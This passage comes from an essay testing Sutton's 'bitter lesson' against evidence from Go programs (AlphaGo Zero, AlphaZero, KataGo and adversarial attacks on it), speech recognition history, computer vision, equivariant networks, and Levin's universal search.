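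- After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.
- After 40 days, a second AlphaGo Zero with a larger network beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Both used four TPUs.

DeepMind also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days), network without search | No | 3,055 |
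| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |

The ratings agree with the match. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is 327 points, which predicts a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87

or 87 games out of 100, close to the 89 it won. The table also shows how much AlphaGo Zero still relied on search. Without it, the network that beat Master would have rated slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015.

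Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero that the new method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The matches don't establish that, because AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero differed in many ways besides the use of human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the changes in network design separately, a newer type of network borrowed from image recognition added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Those gains may not carry over exactly to other conditions, but together they would account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

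Master is a better comparison, because it had the same type of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. However, it kept AlphaGo Lee's handwritten features and rollouts, which may have held it back more than the human games did. The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat Master also had a network twice as deep as the three-day version's and trained for more than ten times as long. Neither match isolated the effect of human games, which would have required two runs that were identical except that one started from human play.

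Human knowledge also doesn't seem to have been much of a constraint on a program that beat the best humans 60–0. The results support the weaker conclusion that a program doesn't need human games to reach superhuman Go if it can play millions of its own. This still matters for whether knowledge gives a lasting edge, because a rival without the human games can catch up by using an amount of compute that DeepMind had available in 2017.

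AlphaGo Zero did get some help from people, and Silver and colleagues list it carefully. People gave it:

- the complete rules, so that it could work out exactly what any sequence of moves would lead to;
- a scoring method that gives a clear result even when players stop before settling every boundary;
- a network whose layout matches the grid of the board;
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing, which lets one position serve as eight training examples.

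Perfect rules and instant, correct scoring made the millions of practice games possible, though they include no advice on how to play well.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, was a more general version that could learn other games. It no longer used the symmetries of the Go board or required new networks to win test matches, and it used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs for the self-play. In 100-game matches with a minute per move, the results reported by Silver and colleagues in the AlphaZero paper were:

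| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time to overtake an established program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

The Go result suggests that the symmetries were a convenience, since AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero without them.

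In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Running a large neural network on a position takes far more arithmetic than adding up handwritten features, so searching fewer positions doesn't mean that AlphaZero used less compute. It used its compute to judge positions well and to choose carefully which ones to look at. It learned from its own games to be selective in the way that chess programmers had once hoped to achieve with handwritten knowledge.

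The paper offers an explanation of why Monte Carlo tree search suited a neural network better than alpha-beta did. Monte Carlo tree search averages many of the network's estimates, so their errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta uses minimax, which picks the highest and lowest scores and so tends to pass the largest errors up to the top of the tree. But Stockfish's later success with a small, fast network shows that alpha-beta can work with learned evaluations.

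Chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish normally varies how long it spends on each move, which the fixed minute per move prevented. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. At 70 million positions a second, it examines about 4.2 billion in a minute, many times more than a gigabyte can hold. The version used was also about a year old.

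DeepMind answered most of this in the version of the paper that *Science* published in 2018. In that version's match, Stockfish had more memory and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The first match had probably exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program.

In the original paper, AlphaZero improved faster than Stockfish as DeepMind gave both programs more time per move. This bears on the idea that knowledge gets in the way of compute, because AlphaZero's knowledge, which was learned rather than handwritten, made additional search more productive.

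### How much compute did Go knowledge save?

AlphaZero's method required a huge amount of computation, and outsiders soon looked for ways to reduce it. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo, an open-source Go program that also starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks) for about two weeks. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using 1.4 GPU-years of computation to ELF's 74, or about one-fiftieth as much. With equal numbers of simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final version.

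Wu measured where the savings came from by leaving out one improvement at a time and seeing how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Specific to Go? | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing full searches with many quick ones, so that the program finishes more games | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | No | 1.25 |
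| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and two small shortcuts at the end of the game | Yes | 1.55 |

These factors multiply to 9.1, with 2.6 coming from the two Go-specific improvements and 3.6 from the general ones. Wu suspects the true total is higher, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day test runs ended. Differences in engineering probably account for some of the remaining gap to 50.

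Predicting ownership shows how a little knowledge of a problem's structure can reduce the number of trials a system needs. When AlphaGo Zero loses, it learns only that it lost, and it needs many games to find out where on the board it went wrong. KataGo also learns which points it predicted it would own but didn't, so it can trace the error to the right part of the board. Wu thinks the same method should help wherever an overall result is made up of smaller results that a system can observe.

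The Go-specific inputs include the number of empty points next to each group and whether a common capturing tactic works. They are the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warns about, and they still helped a system that learns by self-play, though not decisively. At the rate compute has been getting cheaper, falling prices would match a factor of 2.6 in a little over two years and the whole factor of 50 in nearly ten. Much of the measured saving came from human knowledge about how to train networks rather than about Go, and even that knowledge doesn't automatically transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more games may be the right priority in Go but the wrong one in chess, where a program may learn more from positions it has searched thoroughly.

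Extra compute seems to improve play more in Go than in chess. The KataGo project, which volunteers have kept training since 2020 over more than 95 million games, estimates that doubling a program's speed adds 150–250 Elo points. Chess programs have gained about 73 points per doubling over the long run. The comparison is rough, because the Go ratings come only from KataGo networks playing one another, which may inflate them.

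### Ladders

Self-play discovers things in a different order from the one in which people learn them. The ladder is one of the first tactics a beginner learns. The attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it by one, the attacker threatens again from the other side, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. Every move is forced, so the outcome depends on what lies at the far end. If one of the defender's stones is already there, the defender escapes. Otherwise the defender loses every stone in the long chain they have built.

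A person can learn to read a ladder in a few minutes and then follow the diagonal by eye. AlphaGo Zero learned openings, endgames and the life and death of groups first, and learned ladders only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Other programs trained in the same way have had trouble with ladders too. To address this, Wu gave KataGo a built-in input that marks which stones a ladder can capture.

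Self-play may not be the main cause of the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. The standard network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, recognised ladders with only 59% accuracy. The other, which also contained transformer layers that can relate distant points directly, reached 80%. The standard network evidently didn't learn to read ladders well from human games, even though the players could read them. A game record contains the moves that resulted from a player's understanding, without the explanation a teacher would give.

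### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same trick works against other leading Go programs, and human experts have learned to do it without a computer's help.

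The attacker found this by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Its search could also use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It therefore had detailed information about how KataGo plays, though not about how to play Go well in general.

In ordinary play, even the best human still needs a handicap against AI. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 put the value of the two stones at about 17 points (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game he chose a long, established corner sequence to use up space in which KataGo could have caught up, then defended his lead.

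In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the ring attack and similar tricks. They trained a new attacker against each defended program, and every attacker learned to get past the defence.

- **Practising on examples.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from handmade positions with rings. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. But a new one, which used a bigger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. (It plays at a superhuman level with 64.) Another attacker beat the version of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.
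- **An arms race.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, after training with about a quarter of the defender's compute.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer in place of KataGo's standard network. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, again at 65,536 simulations.

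Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against an equal with the same habits and blind spots seldom sees a ring in trouble, so it never learns to judge one. That seems plausible, but training on human games may not fix the problem, because rings are rare in those too. Ju and colleagues tested their two networks on 24 games by the original attacker. The attack worked 70% of the time on the standard network, which had trained entirely on human games. It worked only 24% of the time on the network with transformer layers, but that network was tested only on those old games, not against an attacker trained to beat it.

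People understand why a group lives or dies, so they don't need examples of every kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack. KataGo can't use such advice, so its developer has to turn each warning into positions for it to train on. This is a real advantage of knowledge that a system can consult and apply to new cases, but ratings from games between self-taught programs hardly reflect it.

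The defences do make attacks take more computing, and protecting a program against any one known attack takes fairly little, but no defence in these tests held up against an attacker trained specifically to break it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attackers, or letting a program adapt while it is under attack. KataGo's volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but earlier gains in ordinary playing strength had not removed the weakness.

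## Speech and vision: learning from data people made

A Go program can practise alone because the rules of the game determine who has won. Speech recognition and computer vision, the other two of Sutton's cases, have no such rules. The right answer is whatever people would say was spoken or shown in a photograph, so these programs have to get knowledge from people in some form.

### The DARPA speech programme

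Sutton starts with a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants relied on expert knowledge of speech. Others used newer statistical methods that did much more computation, and according to Sutton these won.

The programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and had unusually definite goals, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. By 1976 a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

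Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined many kinds of expertise. Separate programs dealt with sounds, syllables, words, grammar and meaning, and each posted its guesses on a "blackboard" for the others to use. In one run, a user searching a collection of research papers asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The system started from its highest-rated fragments, which included "are" at the beginning and "and Feldman" at the end. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound eliminated 277. Working backwards from "and Feldman", the system found "Feigenbaum" and then "by", and finally found that "any" would join the two halves into a complete sentence.

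The research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) gave its HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") system a similar design. HWIM answered questions about travel plans and allowed a more natural grammar.

### Recognising speech by probability

James Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, also had DARPA money but took a different approach. His system, Dragon, used one mathematical model for every kind of knowledge. As Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, put it, the task is to find the sequence of words that is most probable given the sound. If A is the sound and W a candidate sequence of words, Bayes' rule says that

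P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words.

Erman and colleagues give an example of four phrases that a listener might confuse. With invented numbers, the calculation could go like this:

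| Words | Fit to the sound | Times people say it, per million phrases | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell Bob brings | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| till Bob brings | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| tell Bob rings | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| till Bob rings | 0.15 | 8 | 1.20 |

"Till Bob rings" fits the sound worst, but people say it so much more often that it wins easily.

A hidden Markov model measures the fit to the sound. It represents a word as a chain of states, each standing for a piece of a sound. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. It also produces a sound, with probabilities that depend on the state. The states are "hidden" because the listener hears only the sounds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one.

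Dragon joined the models for all the words into one network that contained every sentence in the grammar. The number of paths through such a network is enormous. If each state had only two possible successors, a three-second utterance would allow about 10⁹⁰ of them. But two paths that arrive in the same state at the same moment have the same possible futures, so the system can forget the less probable one. For each moment *t* and state *j* it needs a single number:

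best(t, j) = the largest value, over all previous states i, of best(t − 1, i) × P(i → j) × P(sound at t | j)

Dragon's largest network had 2,356 states, so a three-second utterance required about 700,000 of these numbers. Like alpha-beta in chess, the method skips a huge amount of work and still finds the best answer.

Later systems learned the probabilities from recordings with transcripts, so engineers didn't have to set them. The system started from rough guesses, calculated how likely each state was at each moment of the recordings, used the results to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeated the process. No round makes the recordings less probable under the model. People have to supply the words, but they don't have to mark where one sound ends and the next begins.

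Linguists had good reason to doubt this approach, since no natural language is a Markov process. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, reply that the model is an approximation rather than a claim about what language is. If something earlier in a sentence matters, the designer can add states that keep track of it.

Dragon recognised 49% of 102 test utterances and 83% of their words, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reports that the older Hearsay-I, a predecessor of Hearsay-II, recognised 31% of sentences and 55% of words over a wide range of tasks. Dragon was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. By Baker's formula for Dragon's running time, its largest network needed nearly three minutes for each second of speech.

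### Who met the target

Dragon wasn't among the systems that DARPA's programme compared at the end, but Harpy drew on it. Bruce Lowerre built Harpy after working out which design choices had mattered most in Hearsay-I and Dragon. Lowerre (1976) explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system* that Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states and the exhaustive search. As Harpy moved through an utterance, it kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far, a technique called beam search, and typically had to match only about 3% of the network.

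The network for a 1,011-word vocabulary had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. It contained a grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how words run together, much of which people had written. Harpy learned its templates for individual sounds and some of the pronunciations from recordings, with human help.

Erman and colleagues reproduce the results of the final tests. The last column gives the average number of words that could come next, a rough measure of how hard the task was.

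| System | Sentences misunderstood | Instructions per second of speech | Possible next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 million | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 million | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 million | 196 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 million | 105 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. Hearsay-II came close with the easier grammar, though on just 22 sentences from one speaker. HWIM and the SDC system had much harder tasks, so their scores aren't evidence that their methods were worse.

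This fits Sutton's account only in part. Whether Harpy counts as a statistical system is debatable. Huang, Baker and Reddy group it with the hidden Markov systems, but Lowerre's thesis lists Harpy's lack of probabilities among the differences from Dragon. Harpy also won with less computation. It used a third as much as Hearsay-II on the same task, because so much of its knowledge was already in the network. Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, called speech understanding one of the few cases in AI in which adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate. Sutton's account fits Dragon's win over Hearsay-I much better, since Dragon was statistical, slower and more accurate.

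The participants' own explanations are more favourable to Sutton. *Report of the ACL 1977 Annual Meeting Panel on Speech Understanding* (Petrick, 1977) records what speakers from three of the groups said when asked why Carnegie Mellon had done so much better. They said that Carnegie Mellon used a narrower grammar. Its more efficient code let it test ten utterances an hour, while BBN tested ten a night. It had no real theory and simply added a dictionary entry whenever it needed one, and it emphasised general AI techniques over linguistic principles. By these accounts, fast testing and general methods helped, even though the system was full of handwritten knowledge.

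Statistical methods won later. Nobody on the 1977 panel knew of a current government contract for speech recognition. Rabiner recalls in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that until the end of the 1970s, only Carnegie Mellon and IBM, where Baker had gone to work, used hidden Markov models for speech. A series of lectures in 1980 introduced the models to Bell Labs, where Rabiner worked. Researchers there extended the method and published a widely read tutorial in 1989. By the early 1990s, hidden Markov models were the preferred technology for speech recognition.

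SPHINX, also from Carnegie Mellon, was one of the systems that settled the matter. Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989) report in *The SPHINX speech recognition system* that it recognised 96% of words on a 997-word task with a grammar that left about 60 likely choices at each point, and 82% with no grammar. Harpy had recognised 97% of words, but with a tighter grammar and 20 training sentences from each speaker, whereas SPHINX needed no training on the person speaking.

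SPHINX also used human expertise. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (1990) describes several ways in which its designers added knowledge to the hidden Markov models. For example, they gave the sounds in short function words their own models and let the model of a sound depend on the sounds next to it. They used phonetics to decide which distinctions to make, then estimated the models' parameters from recordings.

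### From hidden Markov models to deep networks

For the next twenty years, speech recognition improved mostly through more recordings, faster computers and better statistics. Systems used mixtures of bell curves to estimate how well a sound fitted a state. Around 2010, researchers replaced the bell curves with deep neural networks, which have many layers, and at first left the rest of the system unchanged. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out that replacing only this part let researchers keep decades of earlier work.

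On the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations, a network trained on 309 hours of speech cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, roughly six times as much, to do equally well. The amount of human data a system needs therefore depends a great deal on how it learns.

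The networks also replaced some methods based on knowledge of human hearing. For about thirty years, engineers had converted sound into features designed partly to imitate the ear. These features improved the older systems but discarded information. With deep networks, researchers went back to simpler records of how much energy the sound contains at each frequency and let the network find its own features.

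Newer systems have dropped the pronunciation dictionary and the hidden Markov model too. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a single network that turns sound into text, trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. In July 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen ranked first on a public leaderboard, with an average word error rate of 5.63% over eight English test sets. It got 1.6% of the words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10% in recordings of meetings. Canary-Qwen feeds the output of a speech network into a language model, which estimates how likely the words are, the second factor in Baker's formula. That estimate used to come from a small handmade grammar, and now comes from training on a vast amount of human writing, including much of the internet.

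Sutton is therefore right about where speech recognition was heading. Each stage replaced some handwritten knowledge and used more computation and more human data. He mentions the data only in passing, as "huge training sets".

### From edges to AlexNet

Early computer vision researchers tried to work out the steps of seeing and program each one. A program might first look for edges, where brightness changes sharply, and then try to assemble them into shapes. One proposal was to describe shapes using generalised cylinders, the solids made by moving a cross-section along a line while letting it grow or shrink. These describe an arm or a vase fairly well but a bush much less well, and even an arm has few clean edges in a photograph if it is covered by a coat.

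SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, was more modest and far more useful. It finds distinctive points in a picture and uses 128 numbers to record how brightness changes around each one, with eight directions for each of the 16 cells in a grid. It measures these changes relative to the point's size and orientation, so the numbers change little when an object turns or moves further away. By 2010 the best systems for recognising objects computed features like these and then learned from labelled pictures which combinations indicated a cat or a lorry.

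Every entrant in the 2012 ImageNet contest could learn from the same 1.2 million pictures, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The entries differed in how much of their processing people had designed, so the contest did not set knowledge against learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its own features from the raw pixels. With five guesses per picture, their entry missed the right category 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up, which used handmade features, missed it 26.2% of the time. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of several networks, two of which had also been trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error would still have been about 16.4%.

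AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. Its basic design was more than twenty years old and won once there was enough compute and labelled data to train a large version, which closely fits Sutton's account.

But the design of AlexNet, a convolutional network, contained important knowledge about pictures. Its first layer applies the same 96 small filters across the whole image, each covering a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. This assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The layer needs only 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights, whereas a layer of the same size that connected every pixel to every unit would need about 44 billion.

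Sutton acknowledges this, writing that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Krizhevsky and colleagues added a further invariance through the data, by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, since a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat. Many of the filters that AlexNet learned in its first layer were edge detectors, so the early researchers were right that edges were a good place to start, but wrong about what to do next.

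### The Vision Transformer and the crossover

A year after Sutton's essay, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that a network could do without most of the convolutional assumptions too. Their Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. At every layer, each patch can draw information from every other patch, and the network learns which ones matter without being given information about which patches are neighbours.

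The result depended on the amount of training data. When the Google team trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, large Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks. With 14 million pictures the two were about level, and with Google's private collection of 300 million labelled pictures the transformers did better. The best one then classified 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A large convolutional network trained on the same collection reached 87.5% and took about four times as much compute to train. Another convolutional network, which Google had trained by a different method, came close at about 88.5%.

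Such a crossover is easy to produce on paper. Suppose each network's error has two parts, a floor that no amount of data removes and a part that shrinks as the number of training pictures *n*, in millions, grows:

- convolutional network: error = 10 + 10/√n
- Vision Transformer: error = 9 + 20/√n

In an invented example, a convolutional network trained on one million pictures has an error of 20, and a transformer has an error of 29. At 100 million pictures both errors are 11, and at 300 million the transformer's is 10.2 and the convolutional network's is 10.6. The convolutional network learns faster because it doesn't have to learn that nearby pixels belong together. The lowest error it can reach is higher because that assumption is sometimes wrong. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the example of a QR code, where knowing one pixel does little to help predict the next.

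In this model, built-in knowledge substitutes for a certain amount of data, but it stops helping once the remaining errors come from the knowledge itself. This is a more precise version of Sutton's plateau. But if the built-in assumption is exactly true, it doesn't raise the minimum achievable error, and the error curves with and without it need never cross.

In practice, the point at which Vision Transformers overtake convolutional networks is less fixed than Google's results suggest. Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained a Vision Transformer on the ordinary ImageNet pictures alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%, largely by cropping, mixing and recolouring the pictures much more aggressively. These changes again put human knowledge of what doesn't matter in a picture into the data instead of the network. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023),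 Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures. Even with that much data, the networks did not reach convolution's supposed plateau. They did about as well as Vision Transformers with similar compute budgets, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) helps to explain why architecture matters less than one might expect. It measures how consistently a network's output responds when the input shifts or turns. Model size, the amount of data or the training recipe could affect this consistency more than the architecture did. Networks designed to respect a symmetry often break it in practice, because fine detail gets lost or distorted when they process an image on a coarse grid. However, all types of network respected symmetries less well on new images than on their training images.

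Vision Transformers have nonetheless become the usual design for large vision models, including the parts of chatbots that process images, partly because it is convenient to use the same kind of network for text, sound and pictures. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a Vision Transformer with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion pictures with no labels or captions. Meta also trained smaller convolutional networks to imitate it, for devices with less computing power.

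### Symmetry at scale

Sutton names symmetries among the things that researchers should stop building into their systems. Physics offers a good test, because some of its symmetries are exact. If you rotate a whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the objects in it will move in the same way as before, only rotated. A network *f* is equivariant if its predictions always follow this rule:

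f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the scene and g is a rotation, reflection or shift. Rotating the scene and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then rotating.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one. Each network saw three to ten rigid objects at two moments and had to predict where they would be at a third, after falling and colliding. A simulator produced 400,000 such sequences, enough to make data practically unlimited. The training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations, and at each budget the researchers tried several sizes of network. They fitted these curves to the lowest error achievable with compute C:

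- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half as large at every budget. On the first curve, halving the error takes about 13 times as much compute, so building in the symmetry reduced error as much as six or seven years of falling hardware prices would. If the curves continued as fitted, they would meet at about 10²⁷ calculations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never meet.

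The equivariant network's lead grew when the researchers limited the number of different examples. Training the ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted copies closed that gap, as long as it went through the examples thousands of times. With plentiful data, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network kept its advantage. People can therefore supply knowledge of a symmetry through the data, but in this experiment building it into the network's design saved more compute.

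That saving is theoretical for now, because Brehmer and colleagues counted calculations instead of hours, and current hardware and software suit ordinary transformers better. Two networks that use the same number of calculations could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of a thirteenfold saving. The experiment also covered only one task, at computing budgets a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of 2024. And even the "ordinary" transformer was given information about which surfaces belonged to the same object, as well as the fact that objects don't bend, which improved its predictions substantially.

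Evidence from chemistry is mixed. A neural force field predicts the forces on atoms from their positions, and if the molecule turns, the forces must turn with it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, a 2025 study of such networks by Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, found that the error of equivariant networks fell faster as compute grew, and their lead widened. But Brehmer and colleagues cite two prominent projects that tried equivariant networks and saw no benefit. One was AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, which learned from randomly rotated examples instead.

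These results count against the idea that built-in knowledge must stop a network from benefiting from more compute, though they don't show that built-in structure always helps at scale. The equivariant network used extra compute about as well as its rival, and it started ahead. Whether built-in knowledge helps seems to depend on whether it is exactly true and whether the network still runs efficiently with it. Handmade theories of vision and speech were usually not exactly true.

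### Where the human knowledge went

As speech and vision researchers removed knowledge from their programs, they put far more of it into their training data. The categories in ImageNet came from WordNet, a dictionary that linguists and psychologists at Princeton had compiled by hand. Nearly 50,000 people from 167 countries, working online for small payments, then checked which pictures belonged in which category. AlexNet's designers didn't have to know anything about dogs for it to tell apart about 120 breeds, because dog breeders had named the breeds and people had matched the names to photographs.

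Captions reduced the need for labellers. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures on the internet and the text that accompanied them, which people had written for reasons other than training a computer. It then classified ImageNet pictures about as accurately as a standard convolutional network from 2015, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled examples.

Speech and vision are therefore weak evidence that human knowledge offers no lasting advantage. A blind search would have had particular trouble in these fields because it needs a score for every trial, and the only way to score a guess at what someone said is to compare it with what a person heard.

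But the need for deliberate annotation has shrunk. In 2020 researchers at Facebook trained a network called wav2vec 2.0 on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, by hiding parts of the recordings and making it identify what was missing. Ten minutes of transcribed speech were then enough to teach it to transcribe audiobooks, with a word error rate of 4.8% on the clearer recordings. It had learned the sounds of English without anyone labelling them, and needed the transcripts mainly to connect those sounds to letters. It still learned from recordings of people reading books aloud, though, and the system used a language model trained on written text to choose between similar-sounding words.

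## How much search knowledge saves: the mathematics

Knowledge of Go cut KataGo's training by a factor of 2.6, and in one physics experiment a built-in symmetry helped as much as about 13 times the compute. These figures come from particular tasks, but theorists have also derived a general result for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Each useful bit of knowledge halves the search. The derivation starts from a searcher that knows nothing.

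### Searching through every program

Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. The mathematician Leonid Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a paper of two pages, gave a method for attacking any problem of this kind in complete ignorance. Somewhere among all possible computer programs is one that factors numbers quickly. Levin's method, now known as universal search, runs all of them and checks whatever they produce. Because there are infinitely many programs, it has to ration their running time, and it gives the shorter ones more. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the procedure:

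1. Start with a small budget of *t* computing steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ *t* bits, giving a program of ℓ bits *t* × 2^−ℓ steps.
3. If any program produces a correct answer, stop.
4. Otherwise double the budget and go back to step 2.

A three-bit program gets an eighth of the budget, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.

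Let A be the best program for the job, ℓ(A) its length in bits, and T_A(x) the time it needs to solve a particular problem x and check the answer. A gets enough time once the budget reaches 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x). The earlier rounds at most double the total, because 2 + 4 + 8 + … + *t* is less than 2*t*, and the last budget may overshoot by another factor of two. Apart from these small factors, universal search takes

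time ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

The slowdown, 2^ℓ(A), is the same for every x. If the best program needs a thousand times longer for a bigger number, so does universal search. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, call universal search the asymptotically fastest method for someone who knows nothing about a problem except a fast way to verify solutions.

"Asymptotically", like "ultimately" in Sutton's essay, leaves out how long the search may take. If the best solver is 20 bits long, universal search is about a million times slower than that solver. If it is 100 characters long, at eight bits each, it has 800 bits, and the slowdown is about 10²⁴¹. Chedid blames this constant for the method's limited practical use. Marcus Hutter later found a version that searches through proofs about programs. It takes roughly five times as long as the best provably fast solver, plus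 a fixed start-up time to find that solver, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

### How experience shortens the search

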